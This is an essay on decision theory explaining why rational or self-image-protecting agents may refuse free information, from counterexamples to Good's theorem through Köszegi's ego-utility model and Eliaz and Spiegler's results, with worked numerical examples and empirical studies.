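The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" in his blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Good's algebra is correct, so any counterexample must violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

- Beliefs carry no value of their own. Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" excludes anything the agent regards as a cost, so if she dreads the result, the test is not free in Good's sense.
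- The agent is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then act on preferences she now shares. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that actually updating correctly is not enough. If she gives any probability to a mistake, the proof no longer goes through.
- Her evidence is transparent to her, so that after looking she knows exactly what she has learned.
- Looking does not change the states, or anything else on which the success of her action depends.
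- Her preferences obey expected utility, with one definite probability for each state.

Without the first assumption, the agent can have *ego utility*, which is satisfaction drawn directly from a favourable belief about oneself. The other assumptions have exceptions too, and in nearly all of these the agent refuses evidence because of what she or somebody else would do once she had it. One can therefore distinguish ego utility by supposing that the decision has already been made and nobody can act on the result, since an agent protecting her self-image would still rather not know.

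### Ignorance as a strategy

The simplest exception is the union leader who does not poll her members. Polling them would weaken her bargaining position, so the evidence is not free in Good's sense. She does not object to the information itself, and she can hold the poll once both sides have signed the contract.

The other party can also be the agent's own later self. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person whose preferences change over time and who consumes something that may harm her later. She can learn for free how harmful it is, but she cannot commit to a plan.

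An example with invented numbers shows why she might not want to find out. Tomorrow somebody will offer her a cigarette. The pleasure is worth 4, and the later harm is either 6 or 14 with equal probability. Today she thinks that smoking it would be a mistake in either case, but tomorrow she will count only half of the later harm. If she learns nothing more, she will expect a harm of 10, count it as 5, and refuse. If she learns that the harm is 14, she will count it as 7 and also refuse. But if she learns that it is 6, she will count it as 3 and smoke, at a net loss of 2 by today's reckoning. Finding out therefore leaves her worse off by 1 on average, as she judges it today.

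In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, this can lead the person to stop learning while free information is still available. They find that all her successive selves are better off in these outcomes than they would be with full learning.

In the cigarette example, the agent stays ignorant because good news about the risks of smoking might dangerously reassure her. News that smoking is very harmful wouldn't change her plans. This is nearly the reverse of what people do when they protect their self-image.

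People can also use ignorance as an excuse. In an experiment described in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk went on to eat significantly more. Some may not have been interested. But the paper's model explains the avoidance by guilt as well as weak will, since a diner who doesn't know the calorie count can enjoy the meal without feeling bad about it. Guilt is a painful belief about oneself, so a model that includes it also drops Good's first assumption.

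### Evidence that is not transparent

Ahmed and Salow's first counterexample is a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance shows the direction only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a person can reliably tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

Somebody offers her two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd position, and the other pays a dollar if it is at an even one. Before looking, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she buys neither. If she looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she can't rule out are even. She gives even a probability of two-thirds, buys that bet, and loses 60 cents. She would buy the losing bet wherever the hand was, and since she knows this beforehand, she is better off not looking.

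She would learn "52 to 54" only if the hand were at 53. But she cannot use this to work out the hand's position, because she cannot tell that "52 to 54" is what she has learned. As far as she knows, her evidence might equally be "51 to 53" or "53 to 55".

A better objection is that a glance would leave her more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours. If she gave the middle position a probability of 0.8, looking would help her. Ahmed and Salow concede this, but they can restore the problem by changing the price of the bets, as long as she gives each neighbour a probability above 0.25. They claim only that Good's theorem should not depend on whether anybody's eyesight works like this.

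Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, describes a person who knows beforehand which way her belief will move. She is 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white under a red light and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume, and she knows that the two tricks cannot happen together. Suppose that seeing a red wall proves to her that it is red, that smelling real sandalwood proves to her that it is sandalwood, and that she learns nothing from a sense that a trick has fooled.

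If the wall is genuine, she becomes certain that it is. If one feature is fake, the working sense rules out the other trick, and her confidence still rises, to about 99.5%. Her confidence therefore rises in every case, which violates the average-posterior rule. This can also cost her money. Offered a choice between a sure 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is genuine, she now prefers the sure amount, but after looking she would always take the bet, so by her current beliefs she should choose before she looks.

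Salow thinks that such cases prove too much. He imagines asking a friend who knows whether he is popular to paint a white wall red if he is, and to shine a red light on it if he isn't. If seeing a red wall really gave him proof, and the red light left him no wiser, he could look at the wall with a chance of good news and no risk of bad. He finds this absurd, and concludes that evidence must be transparent after all. (He is on both sides of this, as a co-author of the clock argument, but that argument requires only that transparency is not obvious.)

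Whoever is right, this is a poor model of ego defence. In the clock case, the person loses the same 60 cents whether the hand is at an odd or an even position, so the content of the news makes no difference. And if Das's kind of inquiry were possible, a trainee who wanted to think well of herself would arrange one about her own ability and look as often as she could.

### Other attitudes to risk and uncertainty

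Many people have preferences that violate expected utility theory. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) illustrates this with a version of the Allais paradox that uses 100 lottery tickets. People tend to prefer a certain $1,000 to a lottery in which one ticket pays nothing, ten pay $2,000 and 89 pay $1,000. They also tend to prefer a lottery in which ten tickets pay $2,000 and the rest pay nothing to one in which eleven pay $1,000 and the rest pay nothing. Within each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same under both options, so according to expected utility theory they should make no difference. In at least one of the two choices, someone with these preferences would rather not learn whether her ticket is among the other eleven, because if it were, she would switch to the option she now likes less.

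Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows for such preferences. Ordinary expected utility is the utility of the worst outcome plus the sum of each possible improvement in utility multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak lets the agent replace that probability with a smaller weight, such as its square, so bad outcomes count for more.

Suppose that the trainee weighs risks in this way and has a prior of 0.4. Without the test, taking the job is worth −10 + 0.4² × 20 = −6.8, so she declines and gets 0. If she passes, her confidence rises to 0.727, the job is worth −10 + 0.727² × 20 ≈ 0.6, and she takes it. But before the test, she sees a 12% chance of passing and then failing in the job, a 56% chance of declining it and a 32% chance of succeeding. For her, this is worth

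−10 + 0.88² × 10 + 0.32² × 10 ≈ −1.2

which is less than 0, so she refuses a free test. What puts her off is the possibility of a pass, which would tempt her into a gamble she doesn't now want to take. A trainee worried about her self-image would have been hoping for the pass. The effect is also limited. With her original prior of 0.6, the same calculation gives about 0.8 with the test and 0 without it, and she takes the test.

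Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might still be irrational if the goal is accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that an agent who is risk-averse about accuracy can have reason to decline evidence for the sake of accuracy too. This exception doesn't depend on a pending decision, so it still applies after the trainee has made her choice. But it would make her just as wary of evidence about a stranger's ability as of evidence about her own.

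Another departure is to give up definite probabilities. In *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern show that someone who represents her uncertainty by a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring relevant information. One reason is *dilation*, in which new evidence makes her less certain. Suppose an examiner who knows whether the trainee is able will show her a green card or a red one. One colour means "able" and the other "not able", but she doesn't know which is which and won't assign a probability to either possibility. Before seeing the card, she is 60% confident. After seeing either colour, her probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If she judges each option by its worst case, she would take the job without seeing the card but decline it after seeing the card. By her present reckoning, seeing the card therefore leaves her 2 worse off, whichever colour it is.

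The last exception in this group concerns improper priors, which do not add up to one. Suppose that two envelopes each contain a whole number, and someone regards every whole number as equally likely. Before opening either envelope, she has no idea which holds the larger number. Whatever number she finds in the first, only finitely many are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so she becomes sure that the second envelope holds the larger one. She knows in advance that this will happen, and that she would conclude the opposite if she opened the other envelope first. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld concluded in 2008, in a passage that Neth quotes, that Bayesian decision theory with a single, countably additive, proper prior was the only theory they knew of under which no one would ever pay to avoid free data. The trainee has only two states to consider, so this exception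 cannot arise for her.

### Doubting one's own reaction

Neth's exception comes closest to ego defence. He imagines Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A bet on either heads or tails wins $1 if it is right and loses $2 if it is wrong, so she prefers not to bet. She can see the first toss before choosing. That toss is irrelevant to the second, and a perfect Bayesian would ignore it. But Ann thinks there is a small probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and, for example, become 90% sure of tails after seeing heads. She would then make a bet with an expected value of −$0.50. Seeing the first toss therefore costs her $ε/2 on average, so she should decline to look.

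In a second version, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is useful. Ann can make a mild bet, worth $0.33 if she updates correctly, but if she overreacts she will make a reckless one, worth −$2. Neth calculates that she should refuse to look if she puts the chance of overreacting above one in seven. (With his numbers the two bets tie at exactly 90% confidence, so she has to overreact by slightly more than he supposes.)

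Ann may never make this mistake. She only needs some reason to think she might, such as having watched her friends make it. Neth suggests that many people refuse medical tests for a similar reason. A patient may worry that a small, harmless change in a blood marker will alarm him or his doctor and lead to further tests and unnecessary treatment. This explanation is plausible for some patients, but Neth admits he has no conclusive argument for preferring it to alternatives such as fear of bad news.

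The worry can also apply to evidence about oneself. If the trainee who is 90% sure that she is able fails the test, she should still be 69% sure and take the job. But suppose there is a probability ε that failing would crush her and she would turn the job down. Of 100 trainees like her, 26 fail, and 18 of those are able. If all 26 declined the job, they would lose 180 in good outcomes and avoid 80 in bad ones, a net loss of 1 per trainee tested. The test cannot improve her decision, because she should take the job whatever the result. So if she has any doubt about her reaction, she expects to lose ε by taking the test.

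Here the content of the news does matter, because the confident trainee fears a fail and not a pass. She is protecting only her decision, though an observer could easily think she was protecting her self-image. Once she has signed the contract and can no longer turn the job down, she has no reason to refuse to see her result. In this model, expecting to be devastated by a fail can be a reason to avoid the evidence, but expecting to be defensive is not. If the original trainee suspects that she would explain a fail away, the worst she can expect is to take the job regardless, as she would have done without the test.

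## Letting the agent care what it believes about itself

Good's proof stops working once the trainee cares what she believes about herself. The smallest change that lets her care keeps Bayes' rule and adds one term to her utility, which depends on the probability she assigns to being able. She still gets +10 or −10 from the job. She cannot choose the probability itself, only whether to see evidence that might change it.

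Economists call the extra term *belief-based utility*, which covers any satisfaction or distress from holding a belief, including ego utility and dread of a disease. In *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, whose list of pleasures and pains was mostly mental and included those of memory, expectation and a good reputation. Economists dropped these mental pleasures and pains in the middle of the twentieth century, partly because they could not put a price on beliefs.

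In 1982, George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled workers in a dangerous industry. As Molnar and Loewenstein describe it, a worker who takes precautions has to keep thinking about accidents, which is frightening. Even a perfectly informed worker may therefore prefer to believe that the job is safe and go without the precautions. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a review of this research, credits Akerlof and Dickens with being the first economists to point out that some beliefs can be more desirable than accurate ones. But these workers choose their beliefs directly, and a worker who has seen the accident figures and chooses to believe the risk is lower violates Bayes' rule. The model therefore changes the standard agent in two ways at once, by letting it care what it believes and by letting it depart from Bayesian updating.

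Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, showed how to change only one assumption. Their agent has feelings about the future before she knows how things will turn out. She still maximises expected utility, but an outcome now includes her state of mind as well as what happens to her. Botond Köszegi, who applied this approach to self-image, explains in his doctoral thesis, *Essays in Behavioral Economics* (2000), that he kept Bayes' rule so that any new behaviour must come from the one assumption he changed. He did not claim that people who protect their self-image are always rational about it.

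### Why the shape of the curve matters

Someone who enjoys thinking well of herself need not avoid tests of her ability. Suppose that the trainee's pride is proportional to her confidence, so that a probability p of being able gives her kp, where k is how much she cares. By the average-posterior rule, her confidence after the test will average 0.6, the same as now. Her expected pride is therefore 0.6k with or without the test, and she takes it to make a better choice about the job.

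The test changes her expected pride only if pride is a curved function of confidence.

| Pride at confidence p | Without the test | Average with the test |
|---|---|---|
| k√p (concave) | 0.775k | 0.748k |
| kp (straight) | 0.600k | 0.600k |
| kp² (convex) | 0.360k | 0.444k |

A concave curve gets flatter as confidence rises. With √p, a pass would add 0.15k to the trainee's pride and a fail would take away 0.25k, and the slightly better odds of passing don't make up for the difference. If the curve is convex, it gets steeper, so moderate confidence gives the agent little pride and near-certainty gives her a lot. She then has more to gain from a pass than to lose from a fail.

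The general result is *Jensen's inequality*. If v(p) is the value of holding belief p, and v is concave, then

Σₛ P(s) · v(pₛ) ≤ v(Σₛ P(s) · pₛ) = v(prior)

where pₛ is the posterior after result s. The left-hand side is what she expects from her beliefs if she looks, and the right-hand side is what she has if she doesn't. The equality on the right is the average-posterior rule. For a convex v the inequality points the other way.

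Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, derives such a curve for someone who may develop an incurable disease in ten years. Until then, hope is pleasant whether or not it comes true. An informative test raises the total hope of people who will stay healthy and lowers that of people who will fall ill by the same amount. The person should therefore want the test only if hope counts for more when she will stay healthy than when she will fall ill. If Δ is the first weight minus the second, a test that is equally likely to move the probability of health up or down by δ changes her expected utility by Δδ². When hope counts for more among those who will fall ill, Δ is negative and she is better off without a test. Caplin notes that a modeller can also skip the derivation and assume that people can live with average beliefs but not with bad truths.

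A gently curved pride function produces little avoidance when the agent also has a decision to make. If the trainee's pride is k√p, taking the test lowers her expected pride by 0.026k and gains her 2 through better choices. She would refuse it only if k were above about 76, whereas the job is worth at most 10 to her.

### The trainee's pride

Köszegi (2006) uses a much sharper curve in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*. His agent gets a fixed amount of ego utility if she thinks she is good enough for the more ambitious of two options, and none otherwise. The trainee therefore gets ego utility w if she believes the probability that she is able is above one half, which is also the point at which the job becomes worth taking.

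At 60% she already has w. If she passes the test, her confidence rises to 86% and she still has w. If she fails, it drops to 27% and she loses w. The chance of failing is 0.44, so the test costs her 0.44w in expected pride, and it still brings 2 in better choices. She refuses it if

0.44w > 2, that is, if w is above about 4.5.

So thinking herself able need only be worth about half as much to her as doing the job well.

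If she starts at 40% instead, then without the test she declines the job and has no pride to lose. She has a 44% chance of passing, and a pass would raise her confidence to 73%. A pass would give her w and lead her to take the job, which is worth about 4.5 to her on average at that confidence. The test is therefore worth 2 + 0.44w. Both the job and her pride give her reason to take it, and its value to her rises with her pride.

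The trainee who is 90% sure of herself doesn't mind either way, since a fail would change neither her pride nor her plan.

Once the trainee at 60% has signed the contract, she refuses the test if w is above zero, and would give up as much as 0.44w to avoid it.

With the sharp step, the trainee may refuse a weaker test but accept a perfect one. Suppose w is 6. She refuses the test that is right 80% of the time, because it would lower her pride by 2.6 and bring a benefit of only 2. She would take a perfect test, which would lower her pride by 2.4 and bring a benefit of 4. She is more likely to fail the weaker test, and its result is a less reliable guide to the job. In the memory experiments, by contrast, people defended themselves more against criticism that revealed more about them. To match this, a modeller should use a smooth concave curve, on which a more revealing test always lowers pride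 more.

### Köszegi's model

In Köszegi's example, a person works in a record shop and could open her own. Running a shop takes more skill than working in one, and it pays better for people who have that skill. She would also like to believe she could run one.

Her ability is a number q. Her prior is the distribution of q in the population, which is a bell curve. At the start she can draw as many free signals as she likes, each equal to q plus random noise, and she can stop at any time. Köszegi intends the signals to cover both outside feedback and private reflection, which a person can also stop whenever she likes.

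She then makes two choices, one after the other. Each time, the safe option pays 0. The ambitious option pays 1 if she succeeds and −1 if she doesn't, and she succeeds if q plus fresh noise is above zero. The ambitious option is therefore the better bet whenever m, her average estimate of q, is above zero. Her total utility is

w·u(m₁) + x₁ + w·u(m₂) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the two payoffs, m₁ and m₂ are her estimates at the two times, and u is 1 if the estimate is above zero and 0 if it isn't.

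While her estimate is at or below zero, she keeps drawing signals. She has no ego utility to lose, and another signal might raise her estimate above zero and might also improve her choices. If her estimate never rises above zero, she continues until she knows exactly how good she is.

Once her estimate is above zero, a further signal matters only if it eventually takes her estimate below zero. She would then give up w in each period but avoid an ambitious option that was going to lose her money. That option can never lose her more than 1 on average, so if w is 1 or more and the tasks themselves teach her nothing about her ability, she should stop seeking signals as soon as her estimate turns positive. With a smaller w she may continue for a while, because she would want to know if her ability were very low. But Köszegi proves that for any w above zero, there is some chance she will stop before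 she knows the whole truth.

### Too many people who think they are good enough

To see the effect on a whole population, suppose 100 trainees each start out 40% confident that they are able, and 40 of them are. They can repeat the test as often as they like, with independent errors each time. Suppose also that w is above 10, so each trainee stops as soon as she is more than 50% confident.

Each pass multiplies the odds of being able by four and each fail divides them by four, so a trainee stops when she has had one more pass than fails. Every able trainee eventually reaches that point. A trainee who is not able passes only one time in five and has a one in four chance of ever reaching it, so 15 of these 60 trainees do too. As a result, 55 trainees think they are good enough for the job, but only 40 are. The other 45 mostly fail and become increasingly sure that they are not able.

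Yet nobody has made a mistake, because each of the 55 is 73% confident and 40 of them, or 73%, are good enough. Average confidence across all 100 is 0.55 × 0.73, which is still 0.4. A trainee can foresee that she is more likely to end up thinking she is good enough than to be good enough. Compared with finding out the truth, stopping early leads to worse decisions about the job, which lowers her payoff by 1.5 on average, but it raises her chance of ending up proud from 40% to 55%. She gains overall if 0.15w is more than 1.5, so w has to be above 10.

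She does not need to correct for having stopped at a convenient moment. She would have stopped after the same results whether or not she was able, so her stopping adds no evidence about her ability beyond the results themselves.

An experimenter's choice of question therefore affects what he finds. If he asks the trainees whether they are probably able, 55% will say yes and he will call them overconfident. If he asks for a probability, the average answer will be 40%, which is correct. Köszegi points out that only measures that are linear in the agent's beliefs, like the second one, have to be unbiased, and even then only if people start with correct priors. If some people start too pessimistic and others too optimistic, the pessimists will look for more evidence and correct themselves, but the optimists won't. Average confidence will then be too high on any measure.

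Most surveys ask the first kind of question. In one by Meyer (1975), which Köszegi describes, about 100 employees compared themselves with people in similar jobs on similar pay. All but two rated themselves above the median, and the other two put themselves at the 45th percentile. Ego utility might account for part of this, but an easy test can have the same effect on people who don't care about their self-image. If 40% of people are good at something and always pass, and half of the rest also pass, 70% will correctly conclude that they are probably good at it.

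### Shunning the ambitious task

So far the trainee could protect her belief by refusing a test, but sometimes the only test is the job itself. Suppose that doing the job would show her beyond doubt whether she is able, that she can get no other evidence, and that w is 10. If she takes the job, she expects 20p − 10 from the work and 10p in pride afterwards. If she declines, she keeps whatever pride she has now.

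At 60% confidence, the job is worth 2 + 6 = 8 and declining is worth 10, so she declines a job she believes she would probably do well. She would accept if her confidence were above two-thirds. At 40%, the job is worth −2 + 4 = 2 and declining is worth 0, so she takes a job she expects to do badly, because it is her only chance to think well of herself again.

Köszegi finds both effects in his model when only the ambitious task gives feedback. He calls the first *self-image protection* and the second *self-image enhancement*. Self-image enhancement arises only in the later period, because a person who doubts herself at the start can use the free signals instead. It applies to someone who opened her own shop with high hopes, did badly, and keeps it going too long to prove that she can run it.

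As w grows, the agent cares more about being good enough. Her average overconfidence increases, but the chance that she ever tries the ambitious task, and so finds out whether she is good enough, falls towards zero. Köszegi calls this a kind of hypocrisy, and compares her to a man who is happy to criticise other people's performance until somebody asks him to show how it is done. This pattern could also explain why employees rate themselves highly but dislike pay that depends on performance.

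If both options are equally informative, however, the agent can't protect her belief by choosing the safe one, so she acts on her overconfidence and chooses the ambitious one too often. Köszegi applies this to small investors. Picking stocks reveals more about a person's skill than keeping money in the bank does, so some people who think they would be good at it stay out of the market. But trading a lot reveals hardly more than trading a little, so those who do enter trade too much.

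These predictions are testable even though nobody can observe w, because raising the money at stake has the same effect as lowering w. If feedback arrives whatever the person chooses, higher stakes should make fewer people choose the ambitious option, because they will want a more accurate view of themselves first. If feedback comes only from trying, higher stakes should usually make more people try. Without ego utility, the stakes would make no difference in either case.

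An agent with ego utility would also rather get two signals one at a time than both together, since she may want to stop after the first. A standard agent who is going to see both anyway would not care.

### Truck drivers and their test scores

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, tested the central prediction that people who think well of themselves will look for less feedback. Trainee truck drivers at a school in the American Midwest took a numeracy test and an IQ test based on visual patterns (1,016 people had results for the IQ test). Before and after each test, they guessed which fifth of their group they would place in, and earned $2 for each correct guess. Each group had 20 to 30 trainees, who had known each other for more than a week.

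The drivers were overconfident in the usual way. Well over 60% placed themselves in the top two fifths, and very few in the bottom two. After the second guess, the researchers asked whether they would also like to learn their exact score and true position when they collected their pay the following week. The researchers added this question after the study had started, so only 839 drivers answered it for the IQ test and 889 for numeracy.

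The drivers with higher opinions of themselves asked for more feedback. Among drivers with the same actual score, each fifth higher that a driver ranked himself raised the chance of asking by about 3 percentage points for the IQ test and almost 6 for numeracy. For the IQ test, the driver's latest guess about that test mattered, but his guess beforehand and his confidence in numeracy did not, so general self-assurance doesn't seem to explain the result.

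The researchers also checked whether the drivers' guesses could have come from Bayesian updating. If everyone starts from the same prior, updates by Bayes' rule and honestly names the fifth they think most likely, the people who place themselves in the middle fifth should come from that fifth more than from any other. But 40% of the drivers weakest in numeracy placed themselves in the middle fifth, compared with 18% of those who belonged there. This rules out the combination of a common prior, Bayes' rule and honest answers, but it doesn't show which of the three is wrong.

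Burks and colleagues argue that people overstate their ability in order to impress others, so their answers may not reflect what they believe. In support, they found that 55% of drivers who scored high on a personality scale for social dominance placed themselves in the top fifth on the IQ test, compared with 33% of those who scored low. In both groups, 20% actually scored in the top fifth. They kept this explanation in the published version, *Overconfidence and Social Signalling* (2013).

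The dominance result is about what people claim, and the same personality scale did not predict who wanted feedback. It is also unclear whom the drivers were trying to impress, since the researchers had told them their employer would not see their answers. In other studies that Köszegi cites, people still rated themselves highly when they were anonymous or thought a machine could detect their lies.

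Another possibility is that people enjoy good news itself, apart from the belief it leaves them with. Köszegi considered this alternative before the truck study and noted that confident people would then seek the most feedback, because they expect the best news. He rejected it because of experiments such as one by Stahlberg, Petersen and Dauenheimer (1999), in which people wanted more information after bad feedback than after good. The feedback in that experiment was fake, so the experimenters controlled who felt confident, regardless of real ability. Burks and colleagues could only compare drivers who already differed in confidence, and perhaps in other ways, but those drivers were asking about a real result on a test they had just taken.

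The drivers' behaviour is also less clearly at odds with ego utility than it looks. Above the threshold at which the agent thinks she is good enough, the more confident she is, the less she has to fear from an accurate report. Her chance of losing her pride is 40% if she is 60% sure, but only 10% if she is 90% sure. If the drivers wanted only to think they were no worse than average, most of them were already above the threshold, and a little curiosity would be enough to make the most confident ask most often. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to know each person's threshold and find enough people below it, but hardly any of these drivers placed themselves in the bottom two fifths.

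## Checking what the agent still cannot do under Bayes' rule

Köszegi's agent avoids tests because of how her pride varies with her beliefs. If she behaves differently from real people, as the truck drivers suggest she might, a modeller can change that relationship. But some kinds of behaviour are impossible whatever the relationship. In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (2006), Eliaz and Spiegler keep Bayes' rule and let u(z), the value of holding belief z, be any continuous function. Their agent values a signal at the average of u over the posteriors it might give her.

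This curve can cover decisions as well as feelings, so the proofs also apply to an agent who has something to decide. If the trainee can still turn the job down, u(z) is her pride at belief z plus the larger of 20z − 10 and 0, which is what the job is worth to her at that belief.

### Choices of evidence do not reveal the wanted belief

Suppose two trainees have signed the contract, so only their feelings about the result matter. Both are 60% confident that they are able. The first wants to be able, and believing with probability z that she is able is worth 2z − z² to her. The second would rather not be able, perhaps because able trainees get the hardest postings, and the same belief is worth −z² to her.

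| Value of belief z | Without the test | Average with the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2z − z² (likes to think she is able) | 0.840 | 0.756 | −0.084 |
| −z² (dislikes to think so) | −0.360 | −0.444 | −0.084 |

They would give up exactly the same amount to avoid the test, and they would agree about every other test too.

This happens because the two curves differ by 2z, which is a straight line. By the average-posterior rule, the average of 2z after any test is twice the prior, or 1.2, and it is also 1.2 if she takes no test. More generally, let p be the prior and let v(z) = u(z) + a + cz for any numbers a and c. Then for every signal,

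Σₛ P(s) · v(zₛ) = Σₛ P(s) · u(zₛ) + a + cp

The last two terms don't depend on the signal, so v and u rank all signals in the same order. An observer who sees which evidence an agent chooses can learn where her curve bends, but not whether it rises or falls overall. If the curve's slope has a maximum, subtracting a line steeper than that maximum turns a curve that rises everywhere into one that falls everywhere.

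Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a patient who will either live well and die soon or live long in poor health. We can't find out which he hopes for by watching which medical tests he asks for.

The same is true when the job is itself the test. Adding cz to the trainee's pride adds cp to the value of both taking the job and declining it. So shunning an ambitious task doesn't show that she wants to think she is good at it. A modeller who gives her a rising pride curve is assuming that she does, and needs other evidence for it. The memory experiments provide some, since people forget bad news about their central traits but not good news.

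### Wanting the whole truth when nearly certain

Some people's attitude to evidence seems to depend on how confident they are. A patient may want accurate tests when he is fairly sure he is healthy and avoid them when he is fairly sure he is ill. A manager may consult his advisers when he knows roughly what they will say and avoid them when he is undecided. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that no curve can represent either man's preferences, if wanting accurate tests means ranking a perfect test above all other signals.

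Their theorem shows that if an agent who is nearly certain of one state likes a perfect test at least as much as every other signal, she must do so at every prior. If she likes it no better than any other signal, that must also hold at every prior.

The proof for two states is short. Let z be her belief that she is healthy.

1. Subtract a straight line from u so that u(0) and u(1) are both 0. This changes none of her choices. A perfect test always takes her to 0 or 1, so it is now worth 0 at every prior.
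2. Suppose that when she is nearly sure she is ill, she likes the perfect test at least as much as anything else. Pick any belief x between 0 and 1, and a prior p that is close to 0 and below x. There is a test that takes her to x with probability p/x and to 0 otherwise. It is worth (p/x) · u(x).
3. She likes the perfect test at least as much as this one, so u(x) cannot be above 0. Since x could have been any belief, the curve is nowhere above 0. No signal at any prior can then be worth more than the perfect test.

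Reversing the inequalities proves the other half, and the argument works equally well for someone who is nearly sure that she is healthy.

For example, let p be 1% and x be 50%. The test in step 2 passes everyone who is healthy and about 1% of those who are ill. She has a 2% chance of passing, and a pass would raise her belief that she is healthy to 50%. Even someone who is almost certain has a small chance of moving to any other belief if she takes the right test, so her attitude to tests already depends on the whole curve.

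### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about someone who compares a perfect test with every other signal. If she compares it only with not being tested, her choice can change with her prior. Suppose that believing she is healthy with probability z is worth

u(z) = 7z + sin(2πz)

This rises all the way from 0 to 7. It is concave below one half and convex above it.

| Belief that she is healthy | No test | Perfect test |
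|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 5.25 |

She refuses the test when she is fearful and accepts it when she is confident, and she obeys Bayes' rule throughout.

At 0.75, however, she would like another test even better. It gives an all-clear to eight healthy people in nine and an unclear result to everybody else. She has a two-thirds chance of becoming certain that she is healthy and a one-third chance of her confidence dropping to 0.25. The test is worth about 5.58 to her. Unlike the perfect test, it can never make her certain that she is ill. Even at 99% confidence, she would slightly prefer a test that moves her to either 1 or 0.25 over the perfect test, as the theorem implies for anyone whose attitude switches.

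Chen (2024), in *Information Greenhouse*, uses a curve of this kind in a model of doctors and frightened patients, and finds the same switch between priors of one quarter and three quarters. The switch is possible because Chen compares full disclosure only with no disclosure. Chen suggests that it is possible because there are only two outcomes, and that Eliaz and Spiegler's result needs at least three, but the proof above works with two.

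According to Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, most earlier experiments offered people a choice between a signal that reveals everything and one that reveals nothing. Neither that choice nor a simple refusal can show a violation of the theorem. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a study in which 46% of people who had given blood for a test of breast-cancer genes declined to hear the result, but any concave curve can explain that. To find a violation, a researcher would have to offer partial tests as well, and find that confident people rank the perfect test first while fearful people refuse it.

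### Sources that flatter

Eliaz and Spiegler also consider a student choosing among three thesis advisers. The objective adviser always says truthfully whether a thesis is good. The lenient one praises every good thesis and the occasional bad one, and the tough one condemns every bad thesis and the occasional good one. A student who wants to think well of her thesis would presumably rank the lenient adviser first and the tough one last.

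No curve can give her this ranking at every prior above one half. To see why, suppose she is meant to have it whenever the biased advisers make mistakes at most 10% of the time. As before, we can subtract a line so that u is 0 at both ends, which makes the objective adviser worth 0.

Suppose a student is 60% sure that her thesis is good. If the lenient adviser praises one bad thesis in ten, his praise makes her 94% sure, and the fewer mistakes he makes, the closer it brings her to 100%. If he doesn't praise her, she knows the thesis is bad, a belief worth 0. So she can prefer him to the objective adviser only if u is above 0 at the belief his praise produces. This must hold for every error rate from 10% down, so u must be above 0 from 94% up to certainty.

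Suppose a student is 99.5% sure that her thesis is good, and a tough adviser condemns one good thesis in ten. If he praises her thesis, she becomes certain that it is good. If he condemns it, she is still 95% sure, and u is above 0 at that belief. She therefore prefers him to the objective adviser, which contradicts the ranking.

A lenient adviser is more likely to give praise, but his praise is weaker evidence to a Bayesian, as the trainee found when she sought compliments. His leniency therefore need not make him more attractive, though most people expect it to.

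This result matters less in practice than it seems to, because the contradiction arises only when the student is extremely confident. With the curve 7z − sin(2πz) and error rates of 10%, a student ranks the three advisers in the expected order at every prior from one half up to about 91%. At 60%, the lenient adviser is worth 4.44, the objective one 4.20 and the tough one 3.86, though she would rather have no adviser at all, which is worth 4.79. A modeller of moderately confident people can therefore use an agent who prefers flattery to the truth and still obeys Bayes' rule.

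Most people do not seem to prefer flattering sources anyway. Masatlioglu and colleagues compared sources like the tough adviser, whose good news is conclusive but whose bad news leaves some hope, with sources like the lenient one, whose bad news is conclusive. In their first laboratory experiment, 700 people had an even chance of winning $10. About half an hour before the announcement, they could choose between two kinds of clue about whether they had won. The clue could affect only how they felt. Across all the studies, between 67% and 81% preferred conclusive good news to conclusive bad news. Gauriot, Liu and colleagues reran the analysis and confirmed the results in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"* (2024).

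In one study of self-image, 600 people took a short IQ test and guessed how they ranked against 100 others. They could then ask to learn only whether they had beaten a rank somewhat above their guess (the good-news version), only whether they had fallen below a rank somewhat under it (the bad-news version), both, or neither. Among those who wanted the fullest feedback, about 69% preferred the good-news version to the bad-news version, as did 67% of those who preferred no feedback to the fullest. About a third of all participants preferred the good-news version to the fullest feedback, but only a fifth preferred the bad-news version to it.

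In another study, 626 adults aged 40 or over said whether they would take hypothetical tests of a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Among those who would refuse to learn their full result, 19% would take a test that looked only for a protective variant of the gene, but only 4% would take one that looked only for a risky variant, even though the second test would probably be more useful.

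Bayes' rule permits this preference for conclusive good news. An agent with the curve 7z + sin(2πz) and a prior of one half assigns a value of 4.15 to a test that moves her belief to 1 or ⅓, and 2.85 to one that moves it to ⅔ or 0.

### Repairs that keep Bayes' rule

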